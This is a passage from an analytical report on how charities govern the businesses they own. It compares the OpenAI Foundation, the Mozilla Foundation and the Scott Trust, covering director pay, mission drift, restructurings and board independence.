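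The way a charity calculates the fee can create the same problem even when it pays from its own funds. In 2001, the US tax authority ruled privately that one foundation could pay its trustees a percentage of its assets, according to Ahn and colleagues. The ruling set no precedent, and the foundations' main trade association opposed such fees. At a charity whose wealth is mostly stock in the company it controls, a percentage fee would work much like paying directors in stock. If the OpenAI Foundation had paid each director 0.001% of its $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, each would have received $1.67 million a year, and the amount would have risen and fallen with OpenAI's value.

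Who reappoints directors can matter even more than who pays them. At an NHS foundation trust, a separate board of governors, representing patients, the public, staff and others, appoints the outside directors, so the managers those directors oversee have less chance to punish them for asking an awkward question. In the toy model, this keeps p low, which lets the $5,000 fee increase both attendance and objections.

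Staff also reduce the effort of objecting. Suppose an analyst did most of the work of reviewing the unsafe product, reducing the value of the director's effort from $15,000 to $5,000. Even with the $5,000 fee and managers who influenced her reappointment, objecting would then cost her $36,500, less than the $40,000 she expects to gain, so she would speak up. The analyst might also find a problem that the director would have missed.

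The fees OpenAI's outside directors received in 2024 would have paid for four full-time analysts or investigators, at an assumed cost of $240,000 each. These employees would have to report to the outside directors, because anyone whose promotion depends on the chief executive has good reason to omit some findings.

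## What happens to a charity's mission when it runs a large business?

Mission drift is a gradual shift away from an organization's stated purpose, often toward whatever brings in revenue. An analyst working for the outside directors could probably spot an unsafe product, but drift is harder to spot because it happens through many small decisions, each made for a decent reason. The board may never vote on the change as a whole.

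Suppose a charity runs a free clinic and starts selling travel vaccines to cover the rent. Five years later, the vaccines take up most of the nurses' time and the free clinic opens two mornings a week. The charity's mission has drifted, because nobody decided to cut the clinic back. If the board had voted to close the free clinic and told its donors and regulator, it would have made a deliberate change of purpose, which people could have contested. If the vaccine income had paid for a second free clinic, the charity would have grown without drifting.

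Vaccine sales rise in all three versions, so an outsider couldn't distinguish them by revenue alone. They would also need a record of the original purpose, a measure of free care that is independent of sales, and some idea of what the board knew and when. The best evidence comes from decisions in which the mission and the money conflicted. At an AI developer, that might be a decision to delay a release or refuse a contract. A charity that has given up no revenue for its mission in ten years has either been very lucky to avoid such conflicts or has drifted from its purpose.

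### When the product is the mission

In the view of the economist Burton Weisbrod, who edited *To Profit or Not to Profit* (1998), nonprofits would rather avoid commercial activity but take it on to pay for the work they care about. If so, a charity that receives a large donation should sell less. If it keeps increasing its sales, its managers may have come to value the sales for their own sake. Weisbrod worried that nonprofits pursuing revenue would come to behave like ordinary companies.

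His test suits the clinic better than it suits an organization whose product is supposed to be its good work. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes these two kinds of hybrid, or combined charity and business. A "differentiated" hybrid earns money from one activity and spends it on another, as the clinic does. An "integrated" hybrid pursues both goals through a single activity, such as lending to poor people who repay with interest.

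Mission drift is easier to see in a differentiated hybrid, where the commercial and social budgets can be compared, than in an integrated one, where every sale looks like progress. In microfinance, for example, one more loan can bring both more revenue and more social benefit, yet critics have accused lenders of drifting toward profit, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Ebrahim and colleagues argued that the board has to set priorities between the commercial and social goals, and between the people the organization answers to. Their paper is theoretical, however, and five years later Wolf and Mair (2019) wrote in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* that scholars still knew little about which governance features keep social enterprises true to their mission.

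### How drift happens

Mission drift often starts with dependence on revenue. A charity hires staff and signs leases based on the income it expects, and giving up that income later means dismissing people. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (Battilana et al., 2022) reviews research suggesting that organizations can lose sight of social goals as they try to survive and become efficient.

Outside capital can have the same effect much faster. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Investors in the last two funding rounds could reportedly have reclaimed $26.6 billion, plus interest, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. A director who wanted to keep the charity in control had to weigh that goal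 against the risk that investors would demand money the company might not be able to repay.

A growing business also needs people who know how to sell, and most of them come from for-profit companies. Each hire makes sense, but over time fewer people in a typical meeting will ask what a decision does for the mission. In 2019, OpenAI divided its roughly 100 employees into three main areas, none of which was sales: capabilities, safety and policy.

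Equity then gives staff and investors a personal reason to favor growth. OpenAI anticipated this problem when it created its for-profit company in 2019. It allowed only a minority of the charity's directors to hold stakes in the company and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with a large purple box warning that the mission came first, even if they lost money. These safeguards were serious, but they governed votes and contracts and did not stop hundreds of employees with equity from threatening to leave in November 2023.

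This is harder to notice because sales are easier to measure than progress on the mission. OpenAI blurs the two in its tax returns by listing the company's products among the charity's accomplishments, including the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and free access to the model o1-mini in 2024. Altman told employees in 2025 that offering ChatGPT was one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfill the mission. He may be right about the benefits, but a board that measures the mission by product use can't tell if product use stops serving the mission.

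Finally, a charity with a large business recruits directors who understand large businesses. This is reasonable because directors without business experience might not understand the accounts, but the board can gradually lose the members who defend the mission. Pache, Battilana and Spencer found that some hybrid organizations guard against this with rules that guarantee board representation for each of their goals. OpenAI had no such protection in 2023, when three outside directors left and the board did not replace them before it dismissed Altman.

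*The Tightrope of Hybridity* (CoBS Insights, 2025), a discussion among researchers, describes OpenAI's early board as a mix of members who championed its social goal and members who championed its financial one. It attributes the 2023 crisis to the first group's unease about commercial priorities. However, WilmerHale's review found that concerns about finances or the pace of development had not prompted Sam Altman's dismissal.

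### A lender, an insurer and some hospitals

Compartamos, which lends small sums to poor Mexicans, mostly women, began as a charity in 1990 and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. In April 2007, its owners sold about 30% of the shares to the public for roughly $450 million. Richard Rosenberg studied the sale for CGAP, a microfinance research group based at the World Bank, and calculated that borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, condemned the sale as a betrayal of microfinance's purpose.

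Compartamos's profits helped it grow from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006. Tiny loans are expensive to manage, and Rosenberg estimated that only about a quarter of the interest went to profit. Compartamos had also charged high rates as a charity, so the rates are poor evidence that it drifted from its mission. Stronger evidence is that it could have cut them substantially and still made money, but chose not to. Its owners included charities and development agencies, so having shareholders committed to the mission wasn't enough to make it lower them.

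Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, took a route closer to OpenAI's. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, sold about 20% of the shares to the public and kept the rest, which left it in control. At first it gave little to charitable causes in return for the restructuring. After regulators and consumer groups objected, the final conversion in 1996 put more than $3 billion into two new health foundations.

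This eventually became a deliberate and public change of purpose. It preserved the charity's money, but the nonprofit insurer disappeared. Californians got two large grantmakers and an insurance company that answered to stockholders. Whether this left them better off depends on how well the old insurer had served them.

Hospitals offer some evidence that even a full conversion to for-profit status need not hurt patients. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Karen Joynt and two colleagues compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that didn't. The converted hospitals' profit margins improved more, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or in the share of poor patients treated. However, licensing rules, public insurance programs and outside quality data constrain hospitals, and an AI developer faces far fewer such constraints. Stanford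 Social Innovation Review also reports that some hybrid organizations sustain both social and commercial work.

### OpenAI from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI called its 2019 subsidiary, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the charity. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If it had earned $3 billion, the charity would have received the other $2 billion.

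In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it believed it could build the most value "by focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it expected the cap on returns to be lower for later investors.

Neither expectation lasted. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, on terms the companies didn't fully disclose. In 2020, OpenAI built its first commercial product, which gave software developers paid access to its models. OpenAI (2024) later explained that it had needed to show its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital. That is almost exactly the first step in the usual account of drift, and it happened within about a year of the promise. The company moved cautiously at first, writing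 in its return for 2020 that it reviewed every app built on its models before the app went live. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also changed its rules to let the cap rise.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a much larger change. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the charity would hold shares and hire staff for projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI had been what Ebrahim and colleagues call an integrated hybrid, whose charitable purpose was to develop AI well. The plan would have made it a differentiated hybrid, in which a company builds AI and a charity spends some of the proceeds on other good causes. The charity would have become richer but lost its say over the AI development it was founded to guide.

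The word "drift" doesn't fit the proposal itself, which OpenAI announced openly. The publicity also gave opponents time to organize. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a petition to California's attorney general in which nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the charity "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business and wanted the state to dissolve it. Both groups were campaigning for a particular outcome. The board had dismissed its chief executive a year earlier, so it was not simply a rubber stamp, even if it had to take him back.

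On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It kept its plan to abolish the profit cap. Altman argued in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Competition should hold down profits, and a cap costs investors little if they are unlikely to reach it. They had reason to demand its removal mainly if they thought they might. They may also have disliked the complexity, since OpenAI had said that large investors wanted conventional shares.

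In October 2025, the charity exchanged its claim to everything above the cap for a 26% stake. It probably does better under this arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, because it no longer has to wait for other investors to reach their caps. It does far worse if OpenAI creates "orders of magnitude" more value than it would have owed investors and employees, as the company predicted in 2019. At only ten times as much, the old arrangement would have entitled the charity to 90% of the total. The charity's warrant could bring it more shares, but OpenAI hasn't said that these would restore anything close to its old claim.

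The coalition Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal, mainly because of the special terms on safety decisions.

### The charity's own work

According to ProPublica's figures, OpenAI's charity spent about $30 million in total from 2019 to 2024, less than the $51.5 million it spent in 2018 alone.

Most of OpenAI's staff had moved to the new company and were doing the same research there, under the control of the same charity, so these numbers do not show that OpenAI abandoned its mission in 2019. But the charity could do less by itself. It had 11 employees in 2020, two in 2023 and one in 2024. Grants to other organizations made up $10.3 million of its $13 million in expenses in 2020, and nearly all of the $7.8 million it spent in 2024.

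The Foundation has since promised far larger grants, but grants can't replace the direct oversight that the charity's directors lost in 2019. Until then, the charity employed the researchers, so its directors were overseeing their own staff. Afterwards, they depended on a company for information about the research.

### What OpenAI took out of its mission statement

Form 990 also asks charities to describe their mission each year. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and noted that the tax authority can use such answers to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. OpenAI's answer changed most between the 2023 and 2024 returns.

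| Subject | OpenAI's return for 2023 | OpenAI's return for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Safety | AI that "safely benefits humanity"; "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Not mentioned |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Not mentioned |
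| Sharing the benefits | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | Covered only by "all of humanity" |

Most of the attention went to the missing word "safely". Gioino wrote that every earlier return had contained the word, but OpenAI added it only in 2022. The earlier returns had all mentioned "safe" AI technology in some form, though, so 2024 was the first year the mission statement didn't refer to safety at all. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, linked the change to OpenAI's growing focus on profit and wrote that it would now be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety.

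There are good reasons not to read too much into this one word. Outside the mission line of the same 2024 return, the charity still described its work as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The safety conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 also bind its directors more firmly than a sentence on a tax form would.

OpenAI had already used the new wording in March 2019, when it announced its capped-profit company and said it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". So for about five years, OpenAI gave the public one version of its mission on its website and gave the tax authority another. Investors were putting in billions of dollars hoping for a return while the charity still described itself each year as having no need to produce one.

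The deletion of the phrase about financial return is more revealing than the loss of "safely". OpenAI had included the phrase in every tax return from 2016 to 2023, though by the end it no longer described the organization very well. Deleting it made the return more accurate, but also removed a sentence that a regulator or a dissenting director could have quoted against a commercial decision. OpenAI had made a similarly significant edit in 2018, when it dropped a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" a year before taking outside investment.

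Altman signed the 2024 return about three weeks after the restructuring, so in this case the wording changed after the conduct did, as one would expect with drift. A board deliberately changing the charity's purpose would normally decide on the new purpose first.

### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI defends its business by arguing that nobody could pursue its mission on donations. It had raised $137 million in cash gifts, plus computing discounts and credits worth at least another $100 million, but by 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. In May 2025 Altman put the cost of serving everyone at hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. On this view, the business's growth serves the mission, because a charity that stayed small would have kept its principles but had no influence on how AI developed.

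Much of this is convincing. No charity could plausibly have raised enough from donors to build OpenAI's later models, and the company does give many people free access to its products. In December 2024, it reported that more than 300 million people used ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. A developer that builds leading models also learns things about their dangers that a small research group might not.

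But OpenAI's need for capital justifies removing the profit cap better than it justifies the proposal to end the charity's control. OpenAI raised billions of dollars between 2019 and 2024 with both in place. In December 2024 it presented a structure without the charity's control as the way to finance the mission, but five months later it decided to keep that control. The restructuring still went ahead, and Microsoft and the other investors accepted it. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI never had to end the charity's control to raise the money. The evidence about the cap is weaker, because OpenAI never tested whether investors would have bought capped shares on the scale it wanted by 2025.

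The estimated cost of the mission also rose as OpenAI grew. A board that accepts whatever figure managers give it can justify any amount of commercial growth, because the figure rises each time the company reaches it. To check the figure, directors would have had to ask what OpenAI could achieve with a tenth of the money, perhaps by doing safety research on smaller models or by joining another developer. OpenAI had raised the second possibility itself in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. The merger would be a way to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. OpenAI hasn't said in its tax returns or public statements whether the board ever compared these options with raising more capital.

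## How has the Mozilla Foundation overseen the Mozilla Corporation?

The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, has fully owned its main company, the Mozilla Corporation, since 2005. The company makes the free web browser Firefox. Unlike OpenAI, Mozilla has not sold stakes in this business to pay for its work. It funds Firefox mostly with search payments from Google, whose browser, Chrome, is Firefox's largest competitor. Mozilla's directors have had no investors to satisfy, but they have had to worry about losing Google's payments. There is little public evidence that they challenged the company's managers.

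### Three boards

The Mozilla Foundation began in July 2003 as a California charity, according to Mozilla's *About the Foundation*. It created the Mozilla Corporation as a taxable subsidiary on 3 August 2005, according to Surf Wiki's *Mozilla Foundation*. The corporation develops Firefox and reinvests all its profits in Mozilla, so nobody outside the group receives dividends.

As the corporation's only stockholder, the Foundation could choose all of its directors. In June 2026 the Foundation transferred its companies and trademarks to a new charity, Mozilla.org, which now sets long-term strategy and allocates money across the group. Mozilla says the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, so the Foundation still has control, but indirectly. Mozilla explained in *The web is evolving. So are we* that it had grown to include an email company, an AI startup and a venture fund, and wanted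 one organization to coordinate them.

| Board | Directors | Who chooses them | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | 6 | Apparently the sitting directors | Five also sit on Mozilla.org's board |
| Mozilla.org | 9 | The Foundation appoints a majority | Two also sit on the corporation's board |
| Mozilla Corporation | 6 | Mozilla.org, as the owner | One, Mark Surman, also sits on the Foundation's board |

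Surman is president of Mozilla.org and is supervised by its board. He also helps choose most of that board's members, because he has one of the six votes on the Foundation board that appoints them. He is the only Foundation director on the corporation's board, so none of the Foundation's outside directors sits there.

That separation lets Mozilla's outside directors judge the corporation's board without judging themselves, an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, in which nearly every Foundation director also joined the company's board. But Mozilla's outside directors depend on other people to tell them what happens at the corporation, and they have limited time to ask. Mozilla's *Board* lists four meetings a year and describes the Foundation board's job as overseeing the Foundation's own programs. It also lists Angela Plohman, the Foundation's chief operating officer, as a member of the audit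 committee alongside board chair Nicole Wong, so an executive who helps run the charity also helps check its accounts.

The leadership of the Foundation and the corporation used to overlap. Mitchell Baker, who co-founded Mozilla, chaired the Foundation and for part of that time was also the corporation's chief executive. The Foundation's treasurer, Jim Cook, was also on the corporation's payroll until 2017. The corporation was therefore paying the two people best placed to question its finances on the Foundation's behalf.

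### Where the money comes from

Mozilla reported that it earned $658.5 million from Firefox in 2024 and had about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt. *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, from the business site Faster Than Normal, puts search royalties at 86% of revenue. The 86% includes payments from any search engine, but Google is the customer Mozilla depends on, as gHacks pointed out in *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024).

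Only a small part of this money reaches the Foundation. Mozilla reports that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla entities, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. The Foundation's 2024 tax return shows $23.9 million in program revenue, which was probably mostly royalties as well. That is less than 4% of what Firefox brought in. The Foundation itself had $123 million in assets at the end of 2024.

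Leaving most of the money in the Corporation makes sense if a better browser does more for an open internet than grants do, but it also leaves the Foundation with much less money than the company it owns. Since the 2026 restructuring, the Foundation has received an annual operating grant from Mozilla.org. The Foundation's directors can influence the size of this grant because they hold five of the nine seats on the board that controls the money.

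### Depending on a competitor

As the Corporation's owner, the Foundation could have ordered it to replace Google as Firefox's default search engine if it had decided that one that collected less data would suit Mozilla's mission better. But the Corporation would probably have lost most of its income, and its managers could have accurately warned that Firefox would lose many of its engineers.

Mozilla's reserves make that choice more feasible than it sounds. They would have lasted just over two years with no income, based on the roughly $650 million the group planned to spend in 2026. That would give Mozilla time to find other customers and should strengthen its position in negotiations with Google.

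In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, which put Mozilla in an awkward position. An organization committed to an open internet might welcome strong remedies, but a ban on Google's payments to browser makers would have threatened Mozilla's income. Mozilla says its chief financial officer testified in the case, arguing for competition and browser choice. The judge later rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, according to Observer's *Mozilla CEO Anthony Enzor-DeMeo Wants to Challenge Chrome* (2026).

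Mozilla has been trying to find other income for years. In 2025, it said it was investing in "privacy-respecting advertising" because it faced major financial challenges. In October 2026, it began selling Firefox Enterprise, a subscription for businesses that want more control over employees' browsers. gHacks reported that income from Mozilla's earlier subscriptions and advertising fell in 2023, as did royalties. It also called Mozilla's dependence on a single company unwise.

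Mozilla's directors seem to agree with that criticism, since diversifying revenue is one of the group's stated goals. They haven't achieved it, and they fund their attempts with the search payments they want to replace.

### Fees for directors, millions for the chair

The corporation paid Baker $994,000 in 2014 and $6.9 million in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*. Most outside directors of the Foundation received nothing until 2022.

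| Year | Baker's pay from the corporation | Donations and grants to the Foundation | Fees for all the Foundation's outside directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.0 million | $11.7 million | $0 |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $9.6 million | $0 |
| 2021 | $5.6 million | $9.9 million | $0 |
| 2022 | $6.9 million | $9.1 million | $113,243 |
| 2023 | $6.2 million | $7.8 million | $258,120 |
| 2024 | $6.1 million | $6.5 million | $409,997 |

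By 2024, Baker's pay nearly equaled the total the Foundation raised from donors. The Corporation, not donors, paid her, but someone deciding whether to give Mozilla $20 could reasonably wonder why it needed the money.

Firefox's share of browser use fell from a peak near 30% in 2009 to about 3% in 2024, according to Faster Than Normal. It was 2.8% in September 2026, compared with 66% for Chrome, according to Observer.

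The best defense of Baker's pay is that Mozilla's assets have grown by $620 million since 2020. Part of the increase in her pay also came with a bigger job, since she became chief executive after Chris Beard left. Firefox might have lost users under anyone, because Google and Microsoft can promote their browsers through their own operating systems. But Baker did only part of her job as chief executive, because she saved money well while Firefox lost users, and most of Mozilla's income came from a competitor's search payments.

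The Foundation's directors must have known about the pay, because the charity reported it on its tax return every year. It is not known whether any of them objected. Mozilla's public list of board presentations from 2018 to 2024 includes none with executive pay in the title, but this is weak evidence because the presentations are mainly about the Foundation's programs. Baker chaired the board throughout that period, so even if she left the room whenever her pay came up, her colleagues would have had to question the pay of the person who ran their meetings.

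The corporation's compensation committee still has no Foundation director. Its chair is Laura Chambers, who ran the corporation before the present chief executive. She knows the job well, but she now helps set the pay for a post she recently held.

The Foundation's outside directors received modest fees by comparison. In 2024 eight of them received between $37,174 and $78,785 each, and together they earned less than half of what OpenAI's eight outside directors received that year. The Foundation paid its directors itself, whereas OpenAI's businesses paid theirs, but most of the Foundation's income came from the companies it owned, which narrows the difference. In an earlier exception, the corporation paid Foundation director Bob Lisbonne $96,000 a year in 2016 and 2017 for work that ProPublica's summary doesn't describe.

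The board became more active after the fees started. It helped reshape the group's strategy and created Mozilla.org, and its chair left. But little of this should be attributed to the fees, because four new directors also joined in November 2023, and by then Mozilla's problems were harder to ignore.

### Layoffs at the company and the charity

The corporation cut about 250 jobs in August 2020, and Baker's pay doubled the following year. The Foundation's board held a special session in May 2020 and a mid-year review in July, but the titles of its published slides don't show whether it discussed the cuts. An owner wouldn't normally choose which engineers to dismiss, but the Foundation could have asked the corporation's board to hold down executives' pay for a year or two after the cuts. If it did ask, the request had no visible effect.

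In November 2024 the Foundation laid off 30% of its own staff, according to Surf Wiki. Its directors had some warning that money was tight. In Mozilla Foundation's *Programs Overview, AI Strategy Update and 2024 Budget* (2024), slides for a board meeting that February, managers said they were designing financial processes to keep costs "in line with fundraising".

The Foundation spent $4 million more than it took in that year, mainly because its investment income fell from $37.6 million to $6.8 million. It still had net assets of $117.5 million, about 29 times the deficit, though charities have good reasons not to spend their savings on salaries. When the directors oversaw layoffs at the charity, they could have asked its wholly owned company for more money, since that company was part of a group with more than $1 billion in reserves. A smaller staff can sometimes do better work, but there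 is no public record of whether the directors asked for the money or why they preferred the layoffs.

Surman's pay from the Foundation rose from $344,483 in 2022 to $661,886 in 2023, then fell to $610,704 in the year of the layoffs.

### New chairs and familiar faces

Baker left the boards of both the Foundation and the corporation in 2025. Wong became chair of the Foundation, and Kerry Cooper, a former retail executive, became chair of the corporation. In the announcement, Mozilla thanked Baker warmly and presented the changes as part of a renewal that had begun in 2022, but did not say whether she had chosen to leave.

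Having separate chairs is an improvement because Wong can now raise a complaint about the corporation without criticizing her own management, and Cooper can't lead the Foundation's discussion of her own performance.

However, several former outside directors have moved into management. Mohamed Nanabhay left the Foundation's board in September 2022 and now runs Mozilla Ventures, the group's venture fund. Mozilla now lists Amy Keating and Raffi Krikorian, who both joined the board in 2023, as the chief operating officer and chief technology officer of the whole group. Keating had been the corporation's chief legal officer before she became a director.

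These people may be excellent at their jobs, and a board seat is a good way to learn how a complicated group works. But their moves create a problem for the directors who replace them, because a director who might want an executive job has a reason to please the people who would offer it. The job would pay far more than a director's fee of about $40,000, so the prospect of it could influence a director more than the fee does.

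### The turn to AI

The public record of the Foundation's board is more complete on AI than on pay. Mozilla's boards jointly revised the group's growth strategy in 2023, and one of the goals was to show that open source AI could be trustworthy. The Foundation's directors received another AI update in February 2024. For 2026, Mozilla planned to put about 20% of its spending, or roughly $130 million, into AI.

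Mozilla argues that a few companies are coming to control the browser, the search engine and the AI model together, much as Google came to dominate search, and that staying out of AI would leave the open internet undefended. Many Firefox users still disliked the idea of Mozilla entering AI. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo faced a backlash as soon as Mozilla named him the corporation's chief executive, after he had talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), he admitted that he had deserved the backlash.

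Enzor-DeMeo responded by speeding up work on a switch that turns off some or all of Firefox's AI features. About 1% of users turned everything off, and 3% turned off particular features. He wrote that almost nobody had used the switch, but most people never change their settings, so this doesn't show that the other 96% wanted AI. If the 1% applies to all of Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users, about two million people sought out the switch and turned everything off.

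The corporation has continued to add AI. In September 2026 it announced that Smart Window, an AI assistant in Firefox, would offer a model from the French company Mistral. Mozilla promised not to store people's conversations on its servers, according to The Straits Times' *Firefox teams with Mistral for AI browsing* (2026), and users can choose other models. Firefox's head told Ars Technica that fewer than 10% of the browser's engineers work on AI, according to Playtech's *Firefox își schimbă designul și vrea să recâștige utilizatorii Chrome*.

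Mozilla tests its products against what it calls a double bottom line of mission and money. One mission goal is for every product to offer people trustworthy AI "or 'no AI at all'". The switch meets that goal, so it is hard to call the AI work mission drift. Enzor-DeMeo says the backlash and his own annoyance with AI led to the decision to hurry, and he doesn't mention any instruction from the Foundation. Users got the company to change course, although the board had helped to choose the original direction.

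### What full ownership made easier

When Mozilla moved its companies into a new charity, it had no outside stockholders to buy out or persuade, whereas OpenAI needed the agreement of Microsoft and other investors to restructure. All of Mozilla's reserves stay within the group. Mozilla's employees don't hold shares that would lose value if the board dismissed a chief executive, although they could still leave for a competitor.

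Full ownership didn't give the Foundation's directors better information or make them more independent of the people they oversaw. It also meant the corporation had no outside shareholders who might object to its decisions. An investor who owned a tenth of the corporation might well have complained about paying Baker $6.9 million while Firefox lost users, and would have had the standing to be heard.

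It also did not protect Mozilla from pressure by another company. Without owning any shares, Google could do serious damage by withdrawing its payments, much as Microsoft could in November 2023 by hiring OpenAI's staff. Mozilla's directors at least had time to respond, since Firefox lost its users over more than a decade. The directors of an AI developer may have only days to decide whether a model is safe to release.

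## How do the Scott Trust and similar bodies keep control without running the business?

The Mozilla Foundation gets most of its income from the companies it owns, whereas the Scott Trust supports the British newspaper it owns, the Guardian. The trust covers the newspaper's losses from an investment fund that was worth £1.35 billion in March 2026, according to Press Gazette's *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*. Because the Guardian's managers need this money, they have a good reason to answer the trust's questions.

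The Scott Trust chooses the editor, approves the budget and leaves daily business to others. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania also control companies without running them, but they rely on shareholder votes instead of subsidies. Each of the three has been through a public fight over how it used its control.

### From a family trust to a company

C. P. Scott edited the Guardian for 57 years, and his family came to own it. He and the son who succeeded him as editor both died in 1932. Their deaths left another son, John, as owner, and inheritance tax on John's death could have forced the family to sell. In 1936 he handed his shares to trustees.

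In 2008 the trustees replaced this arrangement with a company, The Scott Trust Limited, partly because English law limited how long the old trust could last. The Scott Trust is no longer a trust, and it isn't a charity either, but its constitution bars it from paying dividends, a restriction close to a charity's non-distribution constraint.

The Scott Trust (2025) states in its governance framework that its core purpose is "to secure the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". It also promotes press freedom and liberal journalism elsewhere, but only where this is consistent with that purpose.

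The Scott Trust's purpose of protecting the Guardian's financial and editorial independence is much easier to monitor than a mission of benefiting all of humanity. A director can check whether the Guardian is running out of money and ask the editor whether anyone has tried to influence what she prints. The purpose still leaves room for argument, since a newspaper could stay solvent and independent while its journalism got worse.

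### Who sits on the board?

The Scott Trust has 12 directors, and the sitting directors choose new ones on the advice of a nominations committee. Most serve for five years and can serve another five. Serving longer requires exceptional circumstances and the votes of 75% of the other directors. A member of the Scott family can stay for up to 20 years.

One seat on the Scott Trust board goes to a current Guardian journalist. The staff hold an indicative vote, which the board considers when it makes the appointment. The journalist doesn't represent the staff and has the same duty of confidentiality as the other directors, but gives them a colleague who knows what people in the newsroom think. OpenAI's board in 2023 included executives but no equivalent member from the rest of the workforce.

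The Scott Trust's directors receive modest fees. In the year to March 2025, the chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, received £68,000 and most of the others received £14,000, according to the trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The directors other than the editor received £214,000 in total. In 2024, most of OpenAI's outside directors received at least seven times the Scott Trust's usual £14,000.

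The board meets four to six times a year and holds one away day, so the £14,000 comes to at least £2,000 a meeting, which also has to cover reading and any committee work. The total is too little to live on, which should make it easier for a director to risk losing the seat.

The editor, Katharine Viner, also sits on the board. She received £602,000 as editor and no separate fee as a director. Her presence keeps editorial concerns in view but creates a conflict of interest, because the board's most important task is to choose and judge the editor. She also helps choose the chair, who needs written approval from at least 75% of the directors. The trust tries to limit the conflict by meeting without her at least once a year.

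### Three sets of responsibilities

The Scott Trust owns all of Guardian Media Group (GMG), which publishes the Guardian. GMG has its own board, which supervises the chief executive. A governance framework divides decisions among that board, the editor and the trust.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to publish | The editor |
| Who edits the Guardian, and for what salary | The Scott Trust |
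| Who chairs GMG | The Scott Trust |
| Who is chief executive | The GMG board, after consulting the editor and the trust's chair |
| The annual budget and three-year plan | The chief executive and editor prepare them, the GMG board approves them, and the trust gives final approval |
| Selling a significant part of the Guardian, merging it, or materially changing its business model | The trust, with the support of 75% of its directors |

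As GMG's only shareholder, the trust can also dismiss the company's directors, and it decides any dispute that the others can't settle.

The Scott Trust has a short list of decisions to make, which part-time directors could plausibly handle. They don't have to judge each article, because they have chosen an editor to do it and can replace her. A similar list that included the launch of a new model could have helped OpenAI's directors before 2023.

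The trust still needs information to make those decisions. Its chair normally attends GMG's board meetings without a vote, and GMG's chair attends the trust's. The two boards share an audit committee. The trust also receives a yearly review of how well the GMG board is working and examines the main risks to the Guardian's finances at least once a year.

The rule that lets any GMG director tell the trust anything they know about the company may matter more than all these meetings. It means a worried director doesn't need the chief executive's permission to warn the trust, and can't cite confidentiality as a reason to keep quiet.

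The trust also oversees the readers' editor, who investigates complaints about the Guardian's journalism. This lets the trust hear about problems from someone outside management. But it appoints the readers' editor on the advice of the Guardian's editor, who is responsible for the journalism that readers complain about.

The trust's biggest advantage is money. The operating business spent £17 million more than it took in during the year to March 2026, down from £37 million two years earlier. At that rate the investment fund could cover the losses for almost 80 years, even if it earned nothing. Much of the fund came from selling a stake in Auto Trader, a car-advertising business, so its value doesn't depend on the Guardian's success. With this fund, the trust can turn down a profitable plan that would damage the newspaper.

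### Selling the Observer

In 1993, the Guardian's owners bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791. At the start of 2024, the digital news company Tortoise Media offered to buy it. Guardian Media Group considered the offer for several months and told staff in September that it might sell.

Many journalists were furious. In December they began a 48-hour strike, the first at the Guardian since 1971, according to *Observer staff rally against the sale of their newspaper* (Phillips, 2024). They wanted the Scott Trust to pause the deal. The trust's board instead approved the sale in principle at a nine o'clock evening meeting, as about 500 journalists neared the end of the strike, according to *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media* (Ponsford).

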